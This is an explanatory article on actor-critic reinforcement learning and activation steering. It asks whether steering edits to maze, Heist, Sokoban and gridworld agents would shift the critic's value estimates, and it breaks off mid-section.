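# Reading an actor-critic agent's value estimate after steering its policy toward a new target

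## What do an actor and a critic compute, and what does it mean to steer the agent?

An actor-critic agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error and has two outputs. The policy, or actor, turns each observation into probabilities over the available actions. The critic turns the same observation into a value estimate, a single number that predicts the reward still to come. Engineers add the critic because it makes the policy easier to train, but after training a researcher can also read the value estimate to see how much reward the network predicts from the agent's current position. Steering the agent means changing a few of the network's internal numbers while it runs so that the agent heads for a different place. The value estimate is then of interest because the agent's movements show its new destination but not whether the network also predicts reward there.

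### Reward, discounting and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a numerical signal, the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its situation (its state), takes an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. For example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same agent, reports that reaching the cheese ends the episode and brings a reward of 10. In a successful episode, the reward is therefore zero at every step except the last, when it is 10.

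Most training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999. The discounted total at the start is then 9.91 for a mouse that gets the cheese on its tenth move and 9.06 for one that gets it on its hundredth. The true return is this total counted from the mouse's current square.

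The value of a state s under a policy π is the return to expect from there on average:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]

The average runs over the policy's random choices and any chance events in the environment. The textbook section *Value of a Policy* also defines Q^π(s, a), the expected value of taking action a first and following π from then on. If action a leads to state s′, Q^π(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γV^π(s′). The value of one square therefore depends on the value of the next, and training relies heavily on this dependence.

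The superscript π matters because a square's value depends on how the agent will behave from there. Suppose the mouse is three moves from the cheese. Under a policy that goes straight to the cheese, the square's value is 0.999² × 10, or 9.98. Under a policy that goes to a far corner and stays there, the same square in the same maze has a value of 0. If a policy chooses between these two courses by a coin toss, the value is 4.99. A steering edit changes how the agent behaves, but the critic learned its predictions from the behavior of unedited policies.

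### How PPO trains the policy and the critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO has stayed in use well beyond mazes and video games. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it with the same arrangement of a policy and a learned value function.

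PPO alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the network. To collect experience, the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps (256 for the maze agent) in several copies of the environment at once. The training program keeps the observations, actions and rewards, along with the critic's output for each observation. From these it computes a prediction error for every step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

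V without the superscript is the critic's output, an estimate of V^π. The first two terms are the reward that followed the action and the discounted prediction from the new state, and the last term is the prediction before the action. Suppose the critic's output at a junction is 6.0. The mouse goes up, receives no reward, and the output on the next square is 7.5. The error is 0.999 × 7.5 − 6.0, or about +1.5, so the move turned out better than expected. If the mouse had gone down to a square with an output of 4.0, the error would have been about −2. During training, the critic allows the program to grade a single move long before the episode ends, even though neither square has cheese.

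A single error is only as good as the two critic outputs that go into it. PPO therefore adds in the errors from later steps, with shrinking weights, to get an estimate of the action's advantage:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so the weight on later errors halves about every thirteen steps.

The policy update follows from the sign of the advantage. PPO raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage, but it limits how far either can move in one round. Let ρ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

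min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â )

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 0.40 for going up, a positive advantage gives no incentive to push that probability past 0.48, and a negative one gives none to push it below 0.32. Taking the smaller of the two terms means that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full, so later steps of the same update can undo it. The limit makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, mostly because of one task that went very badly.

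The critic's job is simpler than the actor's. Training reduces the squared gap between its output and a target, (V(sₜ) − Vtarget)². The target is an estimate of the return, typically the sum of the discounted rewards that followed. If the stretch of play ended before the episode did, the target also includes the critic's own discounted output for the last state. When the actor and critic share layers, Schulman and colleagues combine both aims in one objective and add a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The updated policy then plays again, and the cycle repeats. As the mouse gets better at finding cheese, returns go up, and the critic's predictions have to rise too.

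### Acting without the critic

The critic influences the policy through these updates, so its influence stops when training stops. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, contrasts policy gradient methods with action-value methods, which choose actions by estimating how good each one is and so have no policy without those estimates. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, learn a policy that can choose actions "without consulting a value function", although a value function may help in learning the policy.

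At each step, a PPO agent takes an observation, computes action probabilities and draws an action from them. The network may compute a value estimate in the same pass, but the choice of action doesn't depend on it. If an engineer deleted the critic's final layer after training, the mouse would still choose every action with the same probability as before. In an agent that picks whichever action has the highest estimated value, by contrast, a rise in the estimates for one direction would directly cause it to turn that way.

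The value estimate is therefore a second readout of the network, alongside the policy, and can give a researcher information that watching the mouse does not. But the policy chooses the mouse's actions, so a high value estimate near a square cannot by itself make the mouse go there.

### The maze network

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games with algorithmically generated levels. Langosco and colleagues altered the maze game so that the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner during training. Mini and colleagues report that Langosco's team trained fifteen agents, with the cheese confined to a region of 1×1 squares for the first and 15×15 for the last. Each agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Mini and colleagues worked mainly with the 5×5 agent. When the cheese is elsewhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes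 goes to the top right instead.

The network's input is a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the whole maze. It has no memory, because Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent parts of the design they borrowed, so both outputs depend only on the current image. A researcher who wants the value estimate with the mouse in a particular square can therefore draw it there and run the network once, without waiting for the mouse to reach that square.

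According to Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, the image first passes through three convolutional blocks. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input, so each region of the maze corresponds to a region of the grid of numbers inside the network. Each block consists of one convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the grid, and two residual blocks, each of which applies two convolutions and adds the result to its input. That makes five convolutions per block and fifteen in all. After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one list of numbers and sends it through a linear layer, which computes weighted sums.

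At that point the network splits into a linear policy head and a linear value head, which both take the output of the same layer as input. Everything before the split is the shared trunk. The policy head produces scores that become probabilities for five actions (up, right, down, left and do nothing), and the value head produces one number. The whole network has about 3.5 million parameters.

Langosco and colleagues normalized the rewards during training, so the value head's outputs are rescaled. It may not output 9.9 for a square worth 9.9 by the formula above, and differences between squares are more informative than any single value.

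### Steering edits and the test

A steering edit changes the network's activations while the network is running. Activations are the intermediate numbers computed afresh for each image. The edit doesn't change the trained weights or the image, so removing it restores the original agent.

Mini and colleagues edited activations about halfway through the trunk, after the first residual block of the second convolutional block. That layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. By inspecting the channels while they moved the cheese around, they found eleven whose high values follow its position. Their simplest edit sets a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Each position on the 16×16 grid maps onto a position in the 25×25 maze grid, so the choice of activation determines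 the target, called the steered location. The mouse often heads there, though some locations work much better than others. They also copied the activations of all eleven channels from a second maze with its cheese in another place.

Another kind of edit adds a whole pattern of activations at once. The researcher runs the network on two images that differ in one respect, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds some multiple of the difference during later runs:

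new activations = old activations + α × (activations for image A − activations for image B)

Turner gives the example of an imaginary layer with two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, the difference is (1, 1), a "cheese vector". Subtracting it from activations of (0, 0) gives (−1, −1), which the network then uses to compute the rest of its output. In the real network, Turner computed the difference once, with the mouse on its starting square, and used it at every position, so the subtraction does not simply restore the activations of a maze without cheese. To draw the mouse to the top right, Turner took the difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without that path.

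None of these edits puts cheese at the steered location or changes the reward the environment gives. It is less clear what they change in the agent. Mini and colleagues describe the edited channels as goal representations and write of an "internal motivational API", which suggests that the edits give the mouse a new goal. But a channel that tracks cheese might only give a direction to the layers that choose moves, or mark part of the image as important. Under all three accounts, the mouse should turn toward the steered location, so we can't tell from its path which account is correct.

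The test compares two maps of the critic's value estimates. To make the first, a researcher places the mouse on each free square of a maze in turn, runs the unedited network on each image and records the value estimate. The researcher makes the second map the same way, but with the steering edit in place. Suppose the policy now leads the mouse to the steered location. If the value estimates have risen near that location, the predicted reward has shifted along with the mouse's course, as it would in an agent that expects reward there. If the map hasn't changed, the mouse is heading for a place where the critic predicts no more reward than before, which is consistent with the edit redirecting only movement or attention.

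## Which agents have been steered toward new targets, and was the critic read?

Researchers have edited the activations of at least four game-playing agents to change where they go: the maze mouse, an agent that collects keys and a gem, one that pushes boxes onto targets, and one that picks between two routes across a small grid. They judged each edit by the agent's actions, and there seems to be no published experiment that reads the critic's value estimate during such an edit. The four cases are still relevant to the test because reading the critic is only useful if the edit reliably redirects the agent, and because some of these edits push the network well outside its normal activations.

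### Moving the cheese signal in the maze

In an early edit, Mini and colleagues made the mouse ignore cheese by subtracting the cheese vector at every step. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly lowered the probability of the step toward the cheese, while adding it had no such effect. One explanation they considered is that the network already detects any cheese in the image, so a stronger signal changes nothing. They also tried adding random numbers of similar size, which made the policy incoherent, so the cheese vector must do something more specific than disturb the network.

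In some mazes, the subtraction gave the same behavior as removing the cheese from the image, though in a few others it didn't. A vector from one maze also worked in a second maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of the same position. So the edit roughly hides cheese at one location, and the obvious comparison for a critic reading would be the value map of the same maze without cheese.

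The team found the cheese-tracking channels by going through the channels that the cheese vector affected. They noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese, with no other visible effect on its behavior. They then tried moving the positive activations by hand, and chose +5.5 after testing a range of values on a single maze. The edit worked most reliably for targets in the upper part of the maze. The mouse sometimes ignored it, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

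To put a number on this, Mini and colleagues computed a path probability for each target square. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path has t moves, the measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to those moves:

P = ( π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) )^(1/t)

Taking the root keeps long paths from scoring low just because they are long. The team removed the cheese from the mazes, aimed the edit at each free square in turn, and averaged the results. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

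These figures are mainly useful for comparing one edit with another, and they are not arrival rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a pause or a wrong turn only 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. The mouse can hesitate or double back and still arrive, so it will reach the target more often than that.

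It is harder to tell how much of the 0.647 comes from the edit, because Mini and colleagues show the unedited baseline as a heatmap and give no average in the text. The unedited mouse already tends toward the top right, so squares along that route score well without steering. Their heatmap for real cheese has no average either, but it shows that placing cheese on a square draws the mouse there more strongly than either edit does. They conclude from this that the network has other circuits for finding cheese outside the eleven channels.

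Steering also gets weaker away from the mouse's usual route. In a test with seven of the eleven channels, the average path probability fell from about 0.9 for squares on the path to the top-right corner to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, though the edit still raised the probability above the unedited level at every distance. This complicates the critic test because the mouse is easiest to steer toward the upper right, where the cheese always was during training, and the critic may well predict high reward there without any edit. A target far from that corner would give a clearer reading, if the mouse can be steered there.

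Because a hand-set activation of +5.5 is artificial, Mini and colleagues also tested the channels with activations that the network had produced itself. They copied the eleven channels' activations from a second maze and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40 percent when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11 percent means that they carry some other information too.

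A second version of the test, on 30 mazes, averaged the change in action probabilities over all free squares. The contrast was much smaller. The average change was 1.26 percent with activations from a maze with its cheese at a random location, and 0.88 percent with activations from a maze with its cheese in the same place. Eleven other channels, chosen at random, gave 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. But the decision-square figures are more relevant to steering, because an average over the whole maze includes many corridor squares where the mouse has only one sensible way to go, and it doesn't show whether the changes are concentrated at a few important junctions.

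The copied activations also usually failed when the second maze had its cheese in the bottom right, with the mouse going to the top right instead.

The vector that draws the mouse toward the top right also has a one-sided effect. Adding it makes the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it doesn't make the mouse less likely to. When the team added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector in the same run, they got both effects, though they had expected the two edits to interfere with each other.

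All of these measurements come from the policy head. Mini and colleagues report no value estimates, with or without an edit. To map the mouse's behavior, they placed it on each free square, ran the network with and without the edit, and recorded the action probabilities. Also saving the value estimate from each run would have given them both of the value maps that the test needs. Those maps might also have helped with the disputed question of whether channel 55 acts as a belief about where the cheese is or as a motivation to go there.

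### Switching between keys

Heist, another Procgen game, has up to four targets, while the maze has only one. The targets are a blue key, a green key and a red key, which open locks in that order, and a gem behind the locks. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied how an agent trained on Heist selects its next target. The agent's network is related to the maze network but has five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. During about 800 million steps of PPO training on an unlimited supply of levels, the agent learned to finish almost every level. It outputs a value estimate alongside its action probabilities, so the critic test could in principle be run on it.

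The author first checked whether the Heist network has an equivalent of the cheese-tracking channels by recording activations along one route in a T-shaped maze, with each of the four objects in turn at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations rose and fell together along the route (the correlations averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another), but at a different level for each object. In this network, the level of activation therefore matters more than which channel is active.

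If so, shifting the level should change the target. The author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without the edit, it took the blue key first 93 percent of the time, matching the order it had learned. The edit added the same constant to every activation in a layer. With +4.8 added in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first 94 percent of the time. With −5.8, it took the red key first in 52 percent of trials, the highest rate for red in that layer.

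This edit is crude, yet it switches the agent's target cleanly. The author notes that it is difficult to know in advance which constant will produce which target. In the second convolutional layer, a constant of +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75 percent of the time, whereas in the fourth layer, sending it there took a large negative constant. Steering the agent to the gem was hard from most layers. The best result came from the first layer, where the agent took the gem first in half the trials.

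The way the activations change over an episode partly explains this. They are strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit and move toward zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive constant at the start therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The author has no firm explanation for why adding a negative constant sends the agent to the red key.

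This matters for the critic because an agent that already has the blue key is closer to finishing the level, so a well-trained critic should predict a higher return for it. If the constant makes the network compute as though the game were further along, the value estimate could rise throughout the maze, not specifically at the green key. A researcher who read the value only at the green key might mistake that general rise for an expectation of reward there. The value map covers every square, so the researcher could use it to tell the two apart.

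A more targeted edit worked even better. The author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze and left the fourth alone. The corridors stayed open, but the agent went to the untouched arm in every test. This held when the author shuffled the objects between arms, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for the full effect, and leaving out one of them could cut the success rate by up to 25 percent.

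The edit to zero repels the agent from three arms, so the agent heads for the fourth only by elimination. That makes the edit a useful contrast to the clamp on channel 55. If the critic's output dropped in those three arms and stayed the same in the fourth, the policy and the critic would still agree, even though the predicted reward in the fourth arm had not risen.

The author also tried edits closer to the one in the maze, setting one location in one channel to a chosen value. Many of these redirected the agent, but most of the successful ones needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, while zero is an ordinary value for these channels. The author therefore treats the zeroing tests as stronger evidence about how the network selects targets, and the single-location edits as a way to explore what its weights can be made to do.

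The same caution applies to any reading of the critic, because the critic learns its predictions from activations that occur in normal play. When a researcher sets an activation to a level that almost never occurs, the value head can output a high or low number with no basis in its training. A rise in value at the steered location would mean less after such an edit than after one that stays within the normal range.

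The published summary of the thesis reports repulsion rates and the share of trials in which the agent chose each object, but no value estimates. Most of the results come from one saved version of one agent, and some details about individual channels change during training.

### Editing a planned route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited something closer to a plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game for simulating moves, but unlike the maze agent, it has a memory. Its three recurrent layers each keep 32 numbers for each square and update them three times before each move.

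Bush and colleagues first tested whether the memory contains information about future moves. They defined two labels for each square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either label can also be "never". To predict these labels, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for each possible label and choose the label with the highest sum. These probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions mostly joined up into paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network fifteen extra updates.

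The weights of a probe also provide a way to edit the plan. If w is the set of weights for a label such as "never", adding w to the 32 numbers g for a square pushes the network toward representing that label there:

g′ = g + w

Bush and colleagues tried this in levels designed with a short route and a long one. The routes were for walking to the boxes in one set of levels and for pushing the last box to its target in the other. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. It also added the weights for the direction that leads along the long route to the first square of that route. The researchers counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

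As a baseline, they repeated the edits with random weights of about the same overall size. The table gives the success rates for each of the three layers.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same edit, random weights | Box takes long route | Same edit, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

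The trained weights did much better than the random weights in every layer, although redirecting a box was clearly harder than redirecting the agent. The random weights still did surprisingly well for a baseline. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of weights, so some random edits must have diverted the agent quite often. A change of route is therefore weak evidence by itself that an edit altered the agent's plan. The probes' predictions after the edit are better evidence. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the predicted arrows on the rest of the board changed to follow the long route, including on squares that the researchers had not edited.

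These levels suit the critic test better than the maze does, because a Sokoban agent steered onto a longer route still solves the puzzle, only later, while a mouse steered to an empty corner finds no reward there. A researcher can therefore calculate the true return for both Sokoban routes and compare the difference with the change in the value estimate, which should fall slightly if the critic takes account of the new route. The main text of the study reports success rates and probe predictions but no value estimates.

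### Steering a single choice of route

The most recent of the four cases uses the simplest environment. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to move from a start square to a goal by either an upper or a lower route. It took the upper route with probability 0.43 and the lower one with probability 0.57. They aimed to make the upper route more likely than the lower one without changing the network's weights.

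Several existing methods failed. One standard method averages the activations from successful trips along the upper route, does the same for the lower route, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference while the network runs. In the gridworld, this left the probability of the upper route at 0.41. Two more elaborate methods reached 0.45 and 0.49, and a random vector reached 0.45.

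The network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current square. On the start square, where the agent chooses its route, the activations are the same whether it then goes up or down. Any difference between the two averages comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing, so the resulting vector describes where the agent ended up and has little to do with what made it go there.

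The maze network has no memory either, but subtracting activations worked there because of the images Mini and colleagues compared. They kept the mouse on the same square in both images and changed something else in the maze, such as the cheese, so the activations differed at the moment of choice.

Poupart and colleagues solved the problem by using the policy's own gradients. For every move in a small set of trips, they computed how the activations h would have to change to make that move more probable. They then weighted each of these directions by how well the trip turned out and took the average:

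v = average of (Gₜ − b) × ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here Gₜ is a return based on a temporary reward, +1 for reaching the goal by the upper route and −1 for the lower one, and b is a baseline such as the average return. On the start square, the direction for going up differs from the direction for going down, even though the activations are identical. Adding a multiple of v to the activations raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, and the reverse edit raised the probability of the lower route from 0.57 to 0.83. Retraining the weights instead gave 0.86 for the upper route and 0.92 for the lower. The method worked just as well with a single example of each route, and the steered agent's trips were only slightly longer than before.

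On the start square, steering raised the agent's probability of going up from 0.42 to 0.73. But the same vector applies on every square, and it had a side effect at the far end of the upper route, where the agent has to turn down to reach the goal. The probability of going down there fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while the probability of going up, into the edge of the grid, rose from 0.05 to 0.19. So at least part of the vector's effect is to make "up" more likely in general. An observer who saw only the agent's route might well say it had come to prefer the upper route.

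Poupart and colleagues state that a change in behavior does not by itself establish what a steering vector means or how it works. Their own vector is a good example. Its formula contains only the policy's action probabilities and the temporary reward, not the reward that the network learned to predict, and both routes lead to the same goal. If the agent had a critic, we would have no particular reason to expect its value estimates along the upper route to rise. This kind of vector would therefore be a useful comparison for the maze edits, because it changes the agent's course but its construction gives it no direct connection to expected reward.

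The gridworld results include route probabilities, path lengths and how far the edit changed the policy, but no critic readings. The closest thing to a critic in the experiment is one version of the baseline b, which predicts the temporary return from the current square. Poupart and colleagues used it to construct the vector, before any steering, and it made almost no difference to the result (0.81 with it and 0.82 without).

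They also applied the method to chess and to a football simulation. In football, a vector for passing raised one team's average completed passes per match from 6.0 to 29.8, with large variation between matches. These edits change how an agent plays rather than where it goes, so comparing value maps near a steered location has no direct equivalent in these games.

### An open question about the maze agent's two heads

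Before releasing its results, the maze team published a questionnaire inviting readers to predict them. One group of questions, about the critic, asked how often the trained policy's most probable action is also the one that leads to the highest value estimate. For example, if the value estimate is 5 on the square to the left and 10 on the square to the right, the policy and value heads agree if the policy's most probable action is to go right.

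PPO tends to reinforce moves toward squares with higher value estimates, which is a good reason to expect agreement. The questionnaire covered three situations: decision squares in mazes with the cheese anywhere, all squares in those mazes, and squares in the top-right region of the kind of maze used in training.

Two readers posted their answers. For decision squares, one gave an 85 percent chance that the heads agree at least three quarters of the time, and the other gave 20 percent. For the training mazes, they gave 90 and 60 percent. Mini and colleagues promised a later post reviewing the predictions, but there seems to be no published answer to the questions about the value head, and their paper on the agent doesn't cover them.

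The answer would also need careful interpretation, because the discount factor makes the return change little with distance. If a mouse is ten moves from the cheese and its policy always gets there, the true return is 9.92 one step closer and 9.90 one step further away. An error of 0.2% in the critic is enough to reverse that order, so the policy and value heads could disagree on many squares even if the policy is excellent and the critic is nearly right. The difference in return should be larger in mazes where the mouse might never reach the cheese.

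Even a full set of answers would describe only the unedited network, as does the work by Langosco and colleagues on the critic of an agent in CoinRun, another Procgen game. But the test depends on this baseline, because if the mouse often moves toward lower value estimates without steering, the same mismatch during an edit can't be attributed to the edit.

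## What should the value estimate do if the agent expects reward at the steered location?

If the agent expects reward at the steered location, its value estimate should rise as the mouse approaches that location. The estimate near the real cheese depends on whether the network predicts that the reward has moved or that there is now a second one. These changes would be hard to see in the maze agent because its discount factor makes most of them very small. Even a clear rise would not show whether the agent has a false belief about the cheese or a new goal, since both can produce exactly the same values.

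### Four patterns in a corridor

Imagine a straight corridor of 21 squares, numbered 0 to 20. The cheese is at square 0 and is worth 10. Square 20 is empty, but a steering edit sends the mouse there. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example applies the discount factor once for every move to the reward, so the value at square n is 10γⁿ. (The exact formula applies it one time fewer, because the reward comes with the last move. That makes the values slightly higher but doesn't affect the comparisons.)

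With γ = 0.95, the value without steering is 3.97 at square 18 and 9.03 at square 2. If the edit has no effect on the critic, both values stay the same. If the network predicts that the reward has moved to square 20, the value becomes 9.03 at square 18 and 3.97 at square 2. If it predicts a second reward at square 20 in addition to the cheese, both values are 9.03, because each square is two moves from a reward.

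The critic's output could also match the steered mouse's true return, which is 0 from every square because the mouse walks to square 20 and gets no reward there. The table shows all four patterns, and its last two columns repeat the calculation with the maze agent's discount factor of 0.999.

| Pattern | Value at square n | Square 2 (γ = 0.95) | Square 10 (γ = 0.95) | Square 18 (γ = 0.95) | Square 2 (γ = 0.999) | Square 18 (γ = 0.999) |
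|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic unchanged | 10γⁿ | 9.03 | 5.99 | 3.97 | 9.98 | 9.82 |
| Reward moved | 10γ^(20−n) | 3.97 | 5.99 | 9.03 | 9.82 | 9.98 |
| Second reward | 10γ^min(n, 20−n) | 9.03 | 5.99 | 9.03 | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| Cheese missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher needs readings from both ends of the corridor to tell these patterns apart. The first three patterns give the same value at square 10, and a moved reward gives the same value as a second reward at square 18. Only the last pattern matches the true return. An agent that expects reward at square 20 is mistaken, and the researcher is checking whether that mistake appears in the critic's output.

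The second-reward pattern depends on the critic predicting the return of a mouse that goes to the nearer reward. But the maze agent's training mazes had only one piece of cheese each, so its critic might respond to two cheese signals in some other way, such as adding their contributions, which would give 13.0 at both squares. The episode ends at the first piece of cheese, so the mouse can't earn more than 10. An estimate well above 10 would suggest that the edit has pushed the value head outside its normal range.

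It is also safer to read the values near the steered location than on it. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the critic gets no training on images where the mouse and the cheese share a square.

### The maze agent's discount factor

With γ = 0.95, the value at square 18 more than doubles when the reward moves to square 20. With γ = 0.999, it rises only 1.6 percent, from 9.82 to 9.98. To match the first increase with γ = 0.999, the mouse would have to be about 820 moves closer to the reward instead of 16, but the whole maze grid has only 625 squares, including the walls.

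In this agent, the chance of getting the cheese at all matters much more than the distance to it. If the mouse gets the cheese with probability p and needs d moves to do so, the value is

V = p × 10 × γᵈ

Mini and colleagues ran the trained mouse in about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. The average true return at the start of these mazes was therefore at most 7.14. Changing p, the probability of reaching the reward, by 1.6 percentage points would change the value as much as moving the reward 16 squares closer.

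Mini and colleagues found that the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese is close to the top-right corner. If a steering edit made the network compute as though the cheese were near that corner, an accurate critic would predict a better chance of success from almost every square, raising the whole value map by a similar amount, with no clear peak at the steered location. An edit that made the network compute as though the cheese were far from the corner could lower the whole map. However, this critic learned from mazes with the cheese always in the top-right region, where the trained mouse gets it reliably, so it may never have learned that the mouse often fails elsewhere.

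Taking the real cheese out of the maze would make the test more sensitive. A critic that predicts no reward in an empty corridor outputs 0 on every square. A false belief that there is cheese at square 20 would raise that output to 9.98 at square 18 and 9.82 at square 2, even with γ = 0.999. But this only helps if the critic's output falls when the cheese disappears, which a researcher would have to check first. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the output of their CoinRun agent's critic.

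A researcher could also train a new maze agent with a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the differences in value between squares would be easy to see, though the new agent might not have the same cheese-tracking channels.

Reward normalization during training is less of a problem. The usual method divides each reward by a running estimate of how much discounted returns vary. Once that estimate has settled, every reward is divided by the same number, so percentage changes, such as a rise of 1.6 percent, stay the same.

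OpenAI's original Procgen code used a discount factor of 0.999 for PPO but 0.99 to normalize rewards, according to CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, a documentation page from a library of reinforcement learning programs. The maze agent may have the same mismatch, because Langosco and colleagues based their code on Lee's *train procgen pytorch* (2020), which was meant to match OpenAI's code as closely as possible. The mismatch would affect only the number that divides the rewards, and PPO's factor of 0.999 would still determine how the value falls with distance.

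Real mazes also have walls, so two squares can be next to each other in the image but many moves apart. The true return depends on the number of moves, but Mini and colleagues found that the policy is also sensitive to straight-line distance. If two pieces of cheese are the same number of moves away, the mouse is less likely to go to the one farther away in the image. If the critic has learned something similar, a rise in the value estimate at the steered location could extend through walls to squares many moves away. A researcher who looked only along the path to the steered location would miss this.

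### What each account of steering predicts

An edit could send the mouse to square 20 by giving the network a false belief about the cheese, giving it a new goal, making part of the maze more salient, or changing only the mouse's movement. These explanations predict different value estimates, though they partly overlap.

Suppose the edit gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is by changing an internal record that both the policy and value heads use. The critic should then give roughly the values it would give if the cheese really were at the steered location. A researcher can easily check this by drawing the cheese there, running the unedited network and comparing its value map with the edited network's.

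A reader of the maze team's original blog post made a related point about the cheese vector. Subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would give the network a picture without cheese, and the reader expected subtraction to work the same way in later layers as long as the network was mainly decoding the image. The reader reasoned that the network must have started to plan its moves at the layer where subtraction stopped working. On this view, an edit in an early layer should change the value map as much as a change in the image does, while an edit in a later layer might affect only the policy.

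Whether a false belief gives the moved-reward or the second-reward pattern depends on the edit. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 leaves the positive activations at the real cheese in place, so the channel indicates cheese in two locations, which should give something like the second-reward pattern. Mini and colleagues also tried replacing all the other activations in the channel with a single value. The mouse went to the steered location about as well as before but was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the signal for it. This is closer to the moved-reward pattern, though the other ten channels still indicated the original position. Copying all eleven channels from another maze should come closer still.

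If steering gives the agent a new goal, the agent heads for square 20 whether or not it predicts cheese there. During training, PPO adjusted the critic to match the rewards that the game gave, and the game never gave a reward for reaching an empty square. A new goal alone should therefore not raise the value of square 20 or change the rest of the value map. If the critic's estimates also reflected the mouse's new behavior, they should fall toward 0, because a mouse that goes to square 20 misses the cheese.

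But a new goal could also raise the value estimate. The policy and the critic might use the same internal signal to mark both where to go and where reward comes. During training, the cheese was the mouse's target and only source of reward, so a single signal could serve both purposes. An edit that moved this signal would change both the mouse's course and the predicted reward.

If the agent expects reward at the steered location, no value map could show whether it has a new goal or a false belief that cheese is there. Suppose one network computes as though there were cheese at square 20, and cheese is worth 10. Another computes as though square 20 were empty, but reaching it is worth 10. Both give 0.95² × 10, or 9.03, at square 18 and 0.95¹⁸ × 10, or 3.97, at square 2. Their values match on every square because the discounted return depends only on the size of the reward and when it arrives,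 not on whether the reward is for cheese or for the place itself.

**Heightened salience.** An edit could also make the network give more weight to one part of the image. In a simple version of this account, the critic's output is a weighted sum of contributions from different regions of the maze:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

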